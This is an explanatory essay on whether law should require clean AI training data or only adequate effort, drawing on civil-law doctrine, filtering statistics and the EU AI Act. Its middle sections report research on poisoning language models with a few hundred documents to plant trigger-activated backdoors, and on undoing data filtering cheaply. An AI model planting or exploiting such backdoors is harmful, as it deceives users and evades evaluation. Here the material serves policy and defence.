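# Best-efforts and outcome duties for AI training data

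## Duties of result and duties of effort

Training data is the text, images and other material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Faults in the data can carry over into the model's output, and lawmakers have begun to regulate training data. A law can require the data to be clean, so that a developer breaks the law whenever the data contains something bad, or it can require the developer to make an adequate effort to clean it. The largest models learn from a sizeable share of the public web, which no one can check in full, so even careful developers can break a law that requires clean data. If the law requires only effort, some people are harmed even though no developer has broken it.

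Suppose a company trains a chatbot on web pages. It builds filters, tests them on samples, has staff read some of what the filters let pass, and keeps records. It still misses one page, which looks like a clinic's leaflet but gives the dose of a children's painkiller at ten times the safe amount. Months later a parent asks the chatbot about the dose, the chatbot repeats the figure, and the child ends up in hospital.

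Under strict liability, the company must pay for harm it caused, even without proof that it was at fault. The family still has to show that the chatbot's answer caused the injury, but the quality of the filters doesn't matter. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer under this rule may owe damages despite having taken all due care.

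Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Here the only dispute is whether the company's filters met that standard. If a reasonable developer would have done no more than the company did, the company owes nothing and the family bears the loss.

A sufficient-measures standard requires a company to adopt adequate, documented precautions, and a regulator can enforce it before any harm occurs. The child's injury might prompt an inspection, but it would not prove a breach. If the inspector finds the filters inadequate, the company faces a penalty. A fine normally goes to the state, so the family would need some other rule to get compensation.

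None of these standards requires the data to be clean. A law that did would put the company in breach on the day the leaflet entered the training set, even if no parent ever typed the question.

### The surgeon and the carrier

Lawyers in civil-law countries, where private law is based on codes, have had names for the two kinds of duty for about a century. An obligation of result, or outcome duty, requires a person to bring about a stated result. They breach it if they don't achieve that result, however much care they took. An obligation of means, or best-efforts duty, requires a person to try to a certain standard, and they breach it only if their effort falls short of that standard.

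The French jurist René Demogue introduced the distinction in a 1925 treatise. Colson (2024) recounts in *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat* that later scholars used it to reconcile two articles of the Napoleonic Code that seemed to contradict each other. One article excused a debtor who had been diligent, while the other excused only a debtor who could prove an outside cause. Belgium has since written both duties into its Civil Code, effective January 2023.

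A carrier has a duty of result. Under the rule translated in Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1784 of the French Civil Code*, carriers are liable for lost or damaged goods unless they prove a fortuitous event or force majeure, roughly an outside event they could not have prevented. Quebec has a similar rule. Canadian Lawyer, reporting on a dispute over a lost watch, noted that a carrier there must get the goods into the recipient's hands and that attempting delivery is not enough.

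A surgeon, by contrast, owes skill and attention but does not promise recovery, which is never certain. But the type of duty depends on the task, not the profession. Colson cites an Antwerp court that treated operating on the correct knee as a duty of result, since chance plays little part in it. Software work can also involve either duty. Éducaloi's *Does the Service Provider Have a Duty to Guarantee a Result*, a plain-language guide to Quebec law, lists installing a program as an outcome duty. Training a model is very different from installing a program, because an installer can see at once whether the program runs.

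In court, the two duties differ mainly in what the claimant must prove. A claimant who was owed only effort must show that the effort fell short, while one who was owed a result need only show that the result is missing. The Belgian code then presumes fault, even if the debtor took care, and the debtor escapes liability only by proving force majeure, which may include an earthquake. A developer probably could not use this defence when a stranger had planted bad material on the web, since developers have known about that kind of sabotage for years and can hardly call it unforeseeable.

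Colson regrets that the Belgian legislature presented only two kinds of duty, because courts and scholars had worked out six grades. The strictest is an obligation of guarantee, which even force majeure does not excuse; a seller's liability for hidden defects is the classic example. A middle grade is the softened outcome duty, under which a debtor who fails to achieve the result is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. This grade is attractive for training data because the developer, not the injured family, holds the filtering records.

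### How to tell which duty someone owes

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, publishes model rules for international commercial contracts. Article 5.1.4 of its Principles (UNIDROIT 2016) defines both duties. A party that owes a specific result must achieve it. A party that owes best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in its position. This standard is lower than the word "best" suggests, because the party does not have to exhaust every possibility.

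The official comments of UNIDROIT (2004) illustrate the difference between the two duties with two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year, sells 13,000, and has therefore failed to perform. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales, so it has no sales target, but it must still take steps such as advertising and visiting customers. Under the comments, a highly specialised firm chosen for its expertise must also meet a higher standard than a less sophisticated one. By this reasoning, a leading AI laboratory would have to match the efforts of other leading laboratories and could not defend itself by comparison with a small start-up.

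Article 5.1.5 then lists four factors for deciding which duty a contract contains. The list is open-ended.

- The way the contract expresses the obligation. A builder who undertakes that the work "will be completed before 31 December" owes the result, and one who undertakes to try owes the effort. Statutes on training data raise the same question of wording.
- The price and the other terms. An unusually high price suggests a guarantee, and so does a penalty clause that applies if the result fails. A firm that sells a small, hand-checked set of medical images at a premium looks more like a guarantor than one that gives away a copy of the web.
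- The degree of risk normally involved. If 22% of past launches have failed, a customer cannot expect a space agency to guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit. A seller who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June has no such excuse.
- The other party's influence over performance. A firm that teaches a client's engineers a new chemical process cannot promise that they will master it, since they may not turn up or pay attention. The AI counterpart is a customer who supplies its own records for training.

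On the risk factor, a model trained on the web seems comparable to the satellite or worse, because at that scale some bad documents will almost certainly get through. Taken alone, UNIDROIT's list would imply that developers owe only a duty of effort.

But the list is meant to show what the parties to a contract intended, and the child in hospital made no contract. Courts also use the distinction outside contract. Colson mentions a Brussels ruling that the Belgian state has a duty of result to hold trials within a reasonable time. When the question is what the law should impose, rather than what two firms agreed, high risk can support the opposite conclusion.

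French law on hospital infections illustrates the distinction. In 1987, bacteria entered a man's knee joint while a radiologist was performing an arthrogram, an X-ray examination of the joint. An appeal court dismissed the patient's claim because he had not proved any fault. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in *Case M.F. v. Dr. Fr* (1999), available in translation from the University of Texas School of Law, and held that a doctor's duty concerning such infections was one of result. A 2002 statute then made practitioners liable only for fault, while hospitals became liable for infections unless they could prove an outside cause.

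A patient who had caught an infection outside hospital challenged the split as discriminatory, but the Conseil constitutionnel (2016) upheld it. It reasoned that infections are more common in hospitals because of the patients they admit, the length of the stays, the procedures and the germs involved, and that hospitals already have a legal duty to organise infection control. A higher risk therefore helped to justify something close to a guarantee, although in UNIDROIT's list it counts against one. The two positions are compatible because UNIDROIT's factor concerns what a party would have agreed to, while the French rule concerns who should bear a loss that will keep occurring. For training data, this means that the impossibility of perfect cleaning does not by itself rule out an outcome duty, but such a duty would function mainly as a rule about who pays for the resulting losses.

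### What a duty demands and how the law enforces it

Whether a duty demands a result or an effort is a separate question from what happens to a developer that falls short, though people arguing about training data often confuse the two. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish rules that mandate safety practices in advance, penalties for breaking those rules, and damages after harm. They also describe licensing, under which a company needs permission before it develops or releases certain systems. Either kind of duty can be combined with any kind of enforcement.

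| Enforcement | The duty demands a result | The duty demands an effort |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation after harm | Strict liability: the developer pays for the injury however careful it was | Negligence: the developer pays only if its care fell short |
| Fines | An offence that is complete as soon as a forbidden image is in the data set | A penalty for poor filtering or missing records, whether or not anyone came to harm |
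| Refusal of market access | A regulator turns away a model whose data exceeds a stated level of contamination | A regulator turns away a model whose developer cannot show adequate precautions |

The table helps show why the label "strict" is a poor guide to how much harm a rule prevents. A best-efforts duty backed by an official who can keep a product off the market may prevent more injuries than an outcome duty that leads only to a damages claim years later.

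The confusion does most damage with strict liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes strict liability as a duty not to injure "full stop", which applies to someone who blasts with dynamite, whereas drivers owe only a duty not to injure negligently. This makes strict liability sound like a promise that nobody will get hurt. It is an outcome duty of a sort, but the outcome it requires is the absence of injury, not clean data, so a developer whose dirty data hurts no one owes nothing. If someone does get hurt, the remedy a court can offer is usually money.

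A company that expects to pay damages for injuries can also decide that paying is cheaper than preventing them. If one more round of filtering would cost $5 million and avert injuries for which the company would otherwise owe $2 million, a company that cares only about its costs will skip the filtering and pay the $2 million. The threat of damages still pushes it to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it averts, and there may be many of these. It will compensate people for the remaining injuries rather than prevent them.

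Even compensation is not assured. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone prove which one, and that no company can pay out more than it has. They add that some harms, such as election interference, are hard to classify as the physical injury or property damage for which tort law compensates people.

### How a model learns, and how its data can fail

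The promises a developer could make about its data depend partly on how the data gets into the model. Developers first gather material, which for a language model is mostly web pages that programs copy automatically, along with books, computer code and, increasingly, text generated by other models. Filtering software then removes duplicates, spam and whatever else the developer chooses to exclude.

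Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text or images. A language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation slightly more likely. After trillions of these steps, the model has learned grammar, facts and styles, along with many mistakes.

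The stages after pretraining use far less material. In fine-tuning, the model trains on selected examples of good answers, many of which people have written or checked. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These stages can teach a model not to repeat something it learned in pretraining, but they do not reliably erase it.

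The false leaflet influences the finished chatbot through tiny adjustments to parameters that millions of other pages also shaped, and is not stored there as a file. A developer that discovers the leaflet after training can delete it from the data set in seconds, but would have to train the model again without it to be sure of removing its effect.

The stages also differ in how much a developer could reasonably guarantee. Pretraining on the web resembles the satellite launch, while fine-tuning on a few thousand examples that staff have read line by line is closer to the steel. UNIDROIT's comments allow for both duties in one contract. For example, a firm that repairs a machine may owe best efforts on the repair as a whole and a result on the replacement of certain parts. A law on training data could similarly require best efforts for some stages and a result for others.

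Data can fail in at least five ways.

- Errors are false statements or wrong labels, like the dose in the leaflet. Counting them requires ground truth, meaning the correct facts or labels against which someone can check the data.
- Unrepresentative coverage is a fault of the collection as a whole. Every photograph in a set of skin diseases may carry the right label, but if nearly all of them show pale skin, a model may miss the same diseases on dark skin. Checking the photographs one by one will not reveal this.
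- Unlawfully used works or personal data may be perfectly accurate. The wrong lies in the use, for instance of a novel whose author's permission the law required, or of a medical history that someone else posted on a forum. The text itself rarely shows whether anyone consented.
- Illegal content is material that the law forbids people to hold at all, such as images of child sexual abuse. Holding it can be an offence whatever the model learns from it.
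- Data poisoning is the placing of material in training data in order to change how the resulting model behaves. If a saboteur had written the leaflet for that purpose, it would belong here and not under errors, though every word of it might be the same.

An outcome duty needs a result that someone can state and check, and this is much easier for some of these failures than for others. "No child abuse images" is a clear requirement, though it may be hard to meet. "Representative" is much less clear until someone specifies which population the data should represent and for what use.

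## Why no developer can guarantee clean training data

A law can easily ban a kind of document from training data, but a developer can remove only the documents it recognises. At the scale of the web, software has to identify most of them, and it misses some banned documents and flags some permitted ones.

Suppose a developer collects a billion documents, and 0.1% of them, or one million, are bad in some way that matters legally. Its filter catches 99% of the bad documents and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. That leaves 10,000 bad documents in the training set. The filter also discards about 10 million good documents, roughly ten of every eleven it rejects.

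Filtering has cut the share of bad documents from about one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. A court might accept that under a best-efforts duty, but it would still find a breach of an outcome duty. To expect no bad documents to remain, the developer would need a filter that misses fewer than one in every million bad documents.

Adding more filters has limited benefit because filters tend to miss the same documents, those that resemble good ones. If three filters each missed 1% of bad documents and their errors were independent, about one bad document in a million would get past all three. But a professionally laid out clinic leaflet whose only error is a dose ten times too high would probably get past all of them.

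A developer can also set the filter to reject anything faintly suspicious, but this discards more good material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took roughly this approach in *Deep Ignorance* when they removed text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter only looked for suspicious terms, and it discarded 8.42% of pretraining documents. For a later, smaller stage of training, they also tried a version that checked flagged documents again, and the second check cleared nearly half of them.

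An error rate of 1% is also optimistic. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to pick out medical words and phrases on web pages. Their best version disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the labels, which other AI models produced. Medicine also overlaps with biology and everyday life, which may be less true of narrower subjects.

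How much a missed document matters depends on what is in it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models, trained for long enough, did better when trained on an unfiltered pool of web text than on filtered versions of it. Spam and badly written pages apparently do a big model little harm, so a law that made developers purge them would remove useful text for little benefit. Deliberate poisoning is more worrying, because even a tiny amount can do harm.

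### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

People can check what the filters let through, but they have to work from random samples. Whether a sample turns anything up depends on how rare the bad documents are. Call their share of the collection r. One document picked at random is clean with probability 1 − r, and n documents are all clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad document is therefore:

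1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a developer would have to check about 12 million documents chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding one. The chance that n documents include no poisoned ones is (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the poisoned fraction, here 0.00000025. That chance falls to 0.05 when n is about 3/r. At a minute per document, a hundred people would need about a year to check them all. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have only a 0.25% chance of including a poisoned one.

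Inspectors who find one also have 249 left to find. For a 95% chance of finding all 250, they would have to read 99.98% of the collection. A developer could have an AI model read everything instead, and this may well become normal practice, but the model would also be a filter that could miss some of them.

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish.

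The backdoor did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A data set can therefore be more than 99.999% clean and still contain enough poisoned text to change how a model behaves, which is a problem for any law that states its requirement as a percentage.

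The 250-document result comes from an experiment with what Anthropic calls "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and more complicated behaviours may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Their largest data set held 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), while leading models train on trillions, so applying the 250 figure to a larger data set is an extrapolation. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since found, using a far higher share of poisoned data, that planted behaviour can persist at low rates through later training and almost never appears on ordinary prompts.

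Planted text also has to reach the training set, and most of it doesn't. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds that text strangers post in web comment sections would reach a training set. They simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using one openly published set of filters, and posted nothing on live sites.

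Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying these figures gives a planted comment about a 0.13% chance, or one in 750, of ending up in the training data. For comparison, 0.13% of documents is about twice the share that Wikipedia contributes to the same data set.

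The filters barely distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones, keeping 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with ordinary ones. Such filters check features like language, length, repetition and prose quality, so false text that is fluently written gets through about as easily as true text.

Some of Graf and colleagues' findings are more reassuring. Planted adverts did not get through, because their content never appears in the extracted text. The comments also had less effect after later training. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, a 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted 19 percentage points towards the companies that the planted text favoured, but only 2.6 points of this shift remained after instruction fine-tuning. Other developers' crawlers and filters may do better or worse. On this evidence, nobody can say how many commercial models contain working backdoors,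 and for the same reason no developer can certify that its own data contains no poison.

### What "free of errors" would mean

The European Commission's original proposal for an AI Act would have required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a vaguer standard than being free of poisoned documents. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) objects that no one can tell whether data is free of errors without knowing the ground truth.

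For some data sets, the ground truth is available. If a hospital has a biopsy result for every patient in a set of scans, a developer can compare the labels with the results and count the mistakes. The developer could then reasonably promise that the labels contain no mistakes, or fewer than ten.

A copy of the web comes with no such answer key, and a developer that had a complete and reliable list of true statements would have little need to train on the web. A page that quotes the tenfold dose to warn parents about it contains the same false number as the leaflet, and so does a crime novel in which a nurse administers it. Neither is really an error, but a program that searched for wrong doses might delete both. On disputed questions, there may be no agreed answer to check against.

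Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Kretschmer and colleagues distinguish errors that push results in one direction from those that make them more erratic. If a lender collects usage data only at certain hours, it leaves out everyone who was offline then, and its credit scores may be systematically unfair to them. Random lens flare in photographs is a serious problem for a self-driving car but much less serious for a system that only makes suggestions to a person. The phrase "free of errors" covers all of these equally. Completeness is even harder to achieve, since a copy of the entire public web would still lack whatever people have kept private or put behind a paywall.

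Correct data also goes out of date, a problem known as concept drift. A page may give the correct recommended dose when a crawler copies it, but two years later the unchanged copy may be wrong because doctors have revised their advice. If the law imposed a continuing duty to keep data free of errors, a developer that did nothing would eventually breach it.

Correcting a page also does not correct a model that has already trained on it. Kretschmer and colleagues point out that collecting new data and retraining can cost a company more than it gains, even where society would benefit. An outcome duty of accuracy therefore needs to specify the date at which accuracy is judged, the reference it is judged against, and whether the developer must fix only the data or the model too.

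### What filtering does achieve

Developers can remove enough bad documents to change what a model learns, though they cannot remove all of them. The best evidence comes from attempts to keep dangerous scientific information out of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. More than 90% of documents contained too few suspicious terms to need a closer look, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. On a test of biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

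Researchers tried to teach filtered models the knowledge that had been kept out of their training data, using up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

These filters worked even though they certainly missed some documents, probably because a model needs many documents to learn a body of science, so removing most of them removes most of the knowledge. A backdoor takes only a few hundred documents, and a single document may be enough to spread one false claim. Whether an imperfect filter is good enough therefore depends on how many missed documents it takes to cause the harm.

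Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual tokens from documents set medical learning back as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Removing whole documents had the effect of about a 30-fold cut.

They also found that small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else. They warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might pick up a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, much as a few poisoned examples can compromise a model.

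Filtering is also cheaper to undo than these multiples suggest. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. But retraining on the removed sequences restored the lost ability, and even for the largest model this cost only about $80 in computing. The team estimates that reversing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost less than $100.

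Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data to retrain on. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that data could be the real obstacle, because the harmless research materials they used, including the tests, cost more than $200,000 to create. They concede that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool, and that filtering does not seem to prevent general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

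A legal duty to filter would also have to specify what to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether text is harmful often depends on its context, and that the web's many languages make filtering harder. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. A developer could therefore fully comply with a list of banned subjects and still produce a model with the capability the list was meant to prevent.

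Two newer techniques outperform filtering, and both deliberately train on the unwanted material.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. During pretraining, they periodically showed the model some of the removed documents and adjusted its parameters to make it worse at predicting them. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone to bring a model with about one billion parameters back to the medical performance of an unfiltered one, but this was still only about two million tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to steer unwanted knowledge into a designated part of the model, which the developer can then delete. When some documents were mislabeled, this removed the knowledge more effectively than filtering.

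A law that banned such documents from training data would also ban both techniques, even where they protect the public better. This objection does not apply to child abuse images, which a developer may not hold at all, but it is a good reason to be careful about banning lawful text on dangerous subjects.

### Guarantees that remain possible

A developer can still owe a result that is within its control, such as a statistical bound on the share of bad documents in its training data. If inspectors read n documents chosen at random and find nothing bad, they can be 95% confident that the bad share of the whole collection is below about 3/n.

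| Random documents read, none of them bad | Highest plausible share of bad documents | Bad documents that could remain in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 12 million | 0.000025% | 250 |

China's rules for generative AI already set pass marks for random samples of training data, and the same arithmetic applies when drug makers test a few vials from a batch for sterility. Such a bound helps against common faults but is nearly useless against poisoning. It also assumes that inspectors can recognise a bad document, but an inspector without medical training would approve the leaflet.

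*LittleLearner* (2026), a project to train language models only on material for young schoolchildren, tested its filter on 6,000 passages written for older pupils. The filter let 2.48% of them through. On reading these, the researchers found only three, or 0.05% of the total, with clearly advanced content such as the exterior angles of polygons. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.13%, at 95% confidence. But this bound holds only for text similar to the tested passages, and a saboteur would deliberately write something different.

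Developers can also guarantee that they will record where each document came from, when they copied it and which filters it passed. Keeping such records is demanding, but outsiders can't make it impossible by planting material on the web. Kretschmer and colleagues argue that liability should push firms to know what their inputs were and how to retrain a system after a breach. Records also help with prevention. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, which a developer can do only if it knows which pages its text came from.

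If the developer keeps the documents themselves, investigators can search them after something goes wrong. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports a search of the full training data of the model OLMo-2, which its developers have published. The search looked for a 15-word passage from each of 346 problems from a well-known mathematics test and found 183 of those passages. Lawyers for the injured child could look for the leaflet in the same way. Open records also let outsiders find what a developer has overlooked, as when researchers discovered links to suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public index of billions of pictures. Records cannot establish whether a document is true.

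The remaining option is to test the finished model. A developer could promise that its chatbot will correctly answer at least 9,990 of 10,000 questions about children's medicines, and anyone with the questions and answers could check. This test is closer to what the family in the example cares about than any measure of the data, and it needs a much smaller answer key than checking the whole web would.

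However, tests can only detect the problems they are designed to detect. Souly and colleagues warn that normal evaluations can miss a backdoor, since the model behaves properly until the trigger appears in its input. Tests are also unreliable evidence of what a model trained on. *How Much Is Left Matters* describes a model that could complete 54.6% of the problems in a mathematics test word for word after seeing the first part of each. A second model, which other developers had built from the first, showed almost no such recall, though it may still have benefited from the first model's exposure to the answers. Even determined attempts to provoke bad behaviour give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks.

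## What EU and Chinese law ask of training data

The European Union and China both first drafted a guarantee of accurate training data, then replaced it with a duty of effort before the guarantee took effect. The EU did this in its AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence in general, and China in a shorter set of measures on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

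### Four versions of one sentence

The European Commission proposes EU laws, which the Council of national governments and the elected Parliament then amend and agree on. Article 10(3) of the AI Act sets the standard for training data. The Commission's proposal of April 2021, as reproduced in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", so a single wrong label would have been a breach if the text were read literally.

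France, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, inserted the words "to the best extent possible" in January 2022. This changed an outcome duty into a best-efforts duty, although the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2022) presents it as a clarification, explaining that data sets "can never be completely free of errors". A developer that misses an error nobody could have found would breach the 2021 text but not the 2022 one.

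The governments kept this wording when they settled their joint position that November, and gave a further reason for it. According to the Council of the European Union's *General approach* (2022), they had made many requirements, including those on data quality, "more technically feasible and less burdensome for stakeholders". This reasoning concerns cost as well as possibility. If perfection is impossible, the law should excuse errors that no one could find, but only cost could justify excusing detectable errors that a developer thought too expensive to look for. The inserted words refer only to what is possible.

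In June 2023, Parliament proposed instead that data sets, expressly including their labels, be "appropriately vetted for errors". It also proposed that all the quality criteria for training data apply only "as far as this is technically feasible" in the market concerned.

| Version of Article 10(3) | Coverage | Errors | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "representative" | "free of errors" | "complete" |
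| Council, November 2022 | "representative" | free of errors "to the best extent possible" | complete "to the best extent possible" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "sufficiently representative" | "appropriately vetted for errors" | "as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "sufficiently representative" | free of errors "to the best extent possible" | complete "to the best extent possible", "in view of the intended purpose" |

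The final text's treatment of errors comes from the Council, and most of its other changes come from Parliament. The Council's wording on errors is more demanding than Parliament's. Parliament's term, "vetted", describes an activity, so a developer that checked its labels, found 500 mistakes and left them in could argue that it had complied. It could not argue this under the final wording, because it could have corrected the mistakes it had already found.

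### What the final wording requires

The phrase "to the best extent possible" comes after "relevant" and "sufficiently representative" and before "free of errors and complete", so the natural reading is that it softens only the last two requirements. Recital 67, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading because it repeats the sentence without the comma between the phrase and "free of errors".

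Article 10(3) therefore contains both kinds of duty. A developer must make its best efforts to keep the data complete and free of errors, but it has an outcome duty to ensure that the data is relevant and representative. The next sentence of the article adds another outcome duty, which is that the data must have "the appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used.

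If a company trains a diagnostic tool on the collection of skin photographs that shows almost only pale skin, and sells the tool to clinics across Europe, the data is not sufficiently representative of their patients. The company can't defend itself by showing that it searched hard for other photographs. It can add a second data set that fills the gap, since the article allows developers to meet the standard with a combination of data sets, or it can narrow the purpose for which it sells the tool.

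The words "sufficiently" and "in view of the intended purpose" make this result achievable. The Commission's first draft did not specify how closely the data had to match the population. The final text requires enough coverage for a particular use, and Article 10(4) requires developers to consider the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will work. A tool that sorts job applications in Portugal doesn't need data about applicants in Finland. The intended purpose also limits how complete the data must be.

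It is less certain how much effort the "best extent possible" demands. Read literally, it goes further than the best-efforts duty in commercial contracts, which UNIDROIT measures by what a reasonable person of the same kind would do. A developer can nearly always check one more document, so a strict court could find that the developer could have removed almost any remaining error. Article 8 points to a milder reading, because it requires developers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they comply with any of the requirements for high-risk systems. The French draft of January 2022 moved that reference into Article 8 so that it would apply to all the requirements, including those on data.

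The same draft recognised that the requirements can conflict, giving the example that privacy favours collecting less personal data while fairness may call for more. A developer that deletes all data on its subjects' ethnic background protects their privacy, but may no longer be able to tell whether its data represents them. The Act addresses this conflict by allowing developers to process some sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

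The official summary above the text in the European Commission's *Article 10* simplifies the law. It still says that data sets must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors", without any qualifier. The page warns that its summaries have no legal force, but a developer that relied on this one would think it had to meet the standard the legislators rejected.

Article 10(2) sets out what the effort consists of. Developers must have data governance practices suited to the system's purpose, and these practices must cover at least:

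- the design choices behind the data, and the assumptions about what it measures;
- how the developer collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it;
- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating;
- whether the developer has enough data, of a suitable kind;
- biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them;
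- gaps that prevent compliance, and how to fill them.

This list grew longer as the requirement on errors was weakened. In 2021 the Commission asked developers only to examine their data for possible biases. The final Act also requires them to address those biases and to know where the data came from. An inspector can check most of this without knowing the ground truth, so the longer list partly makes up for the weaker requirement on errors.

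Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, covers deliberate data poisoning separately. This was a duty of effort from the start, since the Commission's original proposal required measures against poisoning only "where appropriate". But a planted falsehood is also an error, so the 2021 wording of Article 10 would still have required the developer to guarantee its absence.

### Which developers owe these duties, and from when

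Article 10 covers only high-risk AI systems. Some are products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others are used for sensitive purposes in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A general chatbot that answers a parent's question about painkillers would normally fall outside both groups, even though a wrong answer could put a child in hospital.

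The company that trained the chatbot's underlying model has different duties. The Act calls a model that can perform many distinct tasks a general-purpose model. Its developer must keep technical documentation, which covers where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. The developer must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are those large enough to affect the public or society as a whole. These rules require developers to describe their filters but do not set an accuracy standard for the data.

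The legislators had considered stricter duties. The Council's general approach would have applied certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, in a form the Commission would work out after a consultation and an impact assessment. Parliament wanted developers of what it called foundation models to use only data sets subject to appropriate governance. The final law relies mainly on documentation for these models, so the models trained on the most data have the lightest duties on data quality.

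Article 10 contains no exception for data that a supplier chose, though a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model may never have seen that data. Parliament proposed a rule for a related case, in which only the customer held the data. A contract could then have made the customer responsible for a breach. This would have fitted UNIDROIT's view that a party should promise less when the result depends on the other side, but the final article omits it.

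The duties in Article 10 do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the regulation's publication to 24 July 2026, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect three days later.

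| High-risk systems | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 10(3), so developers must still make their best efforts to keep data free of errors and must ensure that it is representative. It gave them more time to prepare and moved the permission to use sensitive data to counter bias to a new Article 4a. The separate duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025.

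### A proposal to rely on liability instead

Some critics thought the whole approach was a mistake. In a paper published in November 2023, shortly before the negotiators reached agreement, Kretschmer and colleagues objected to the data quality criteria in the Commission's original wording. They called the criteria incompatible with basic statistical concepts in machine learning. They also warned that a rule that in effect made firms work with "perfect" data could discourage investment in AI.

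They also found the individual words badly chosen. Requiring data to be relevant adds little, since a system trained on irrelevant data won't work and no one will want it. "Complete" could mean having one fact about everyone in a population, every fact about one person, or every fact about everyone.

The final wording answers some of these objections by no longer requiring perfect data and by tying completeness to the intended purpose, which gives it a more definite meaning. The objection to representativeness still applies, because developers must still achieve it and can't show that they have without knowing a good deal about the population. A hospital may have that information about its patients, but a bank that wants to lend to people who have never had a loan may not have it about them.

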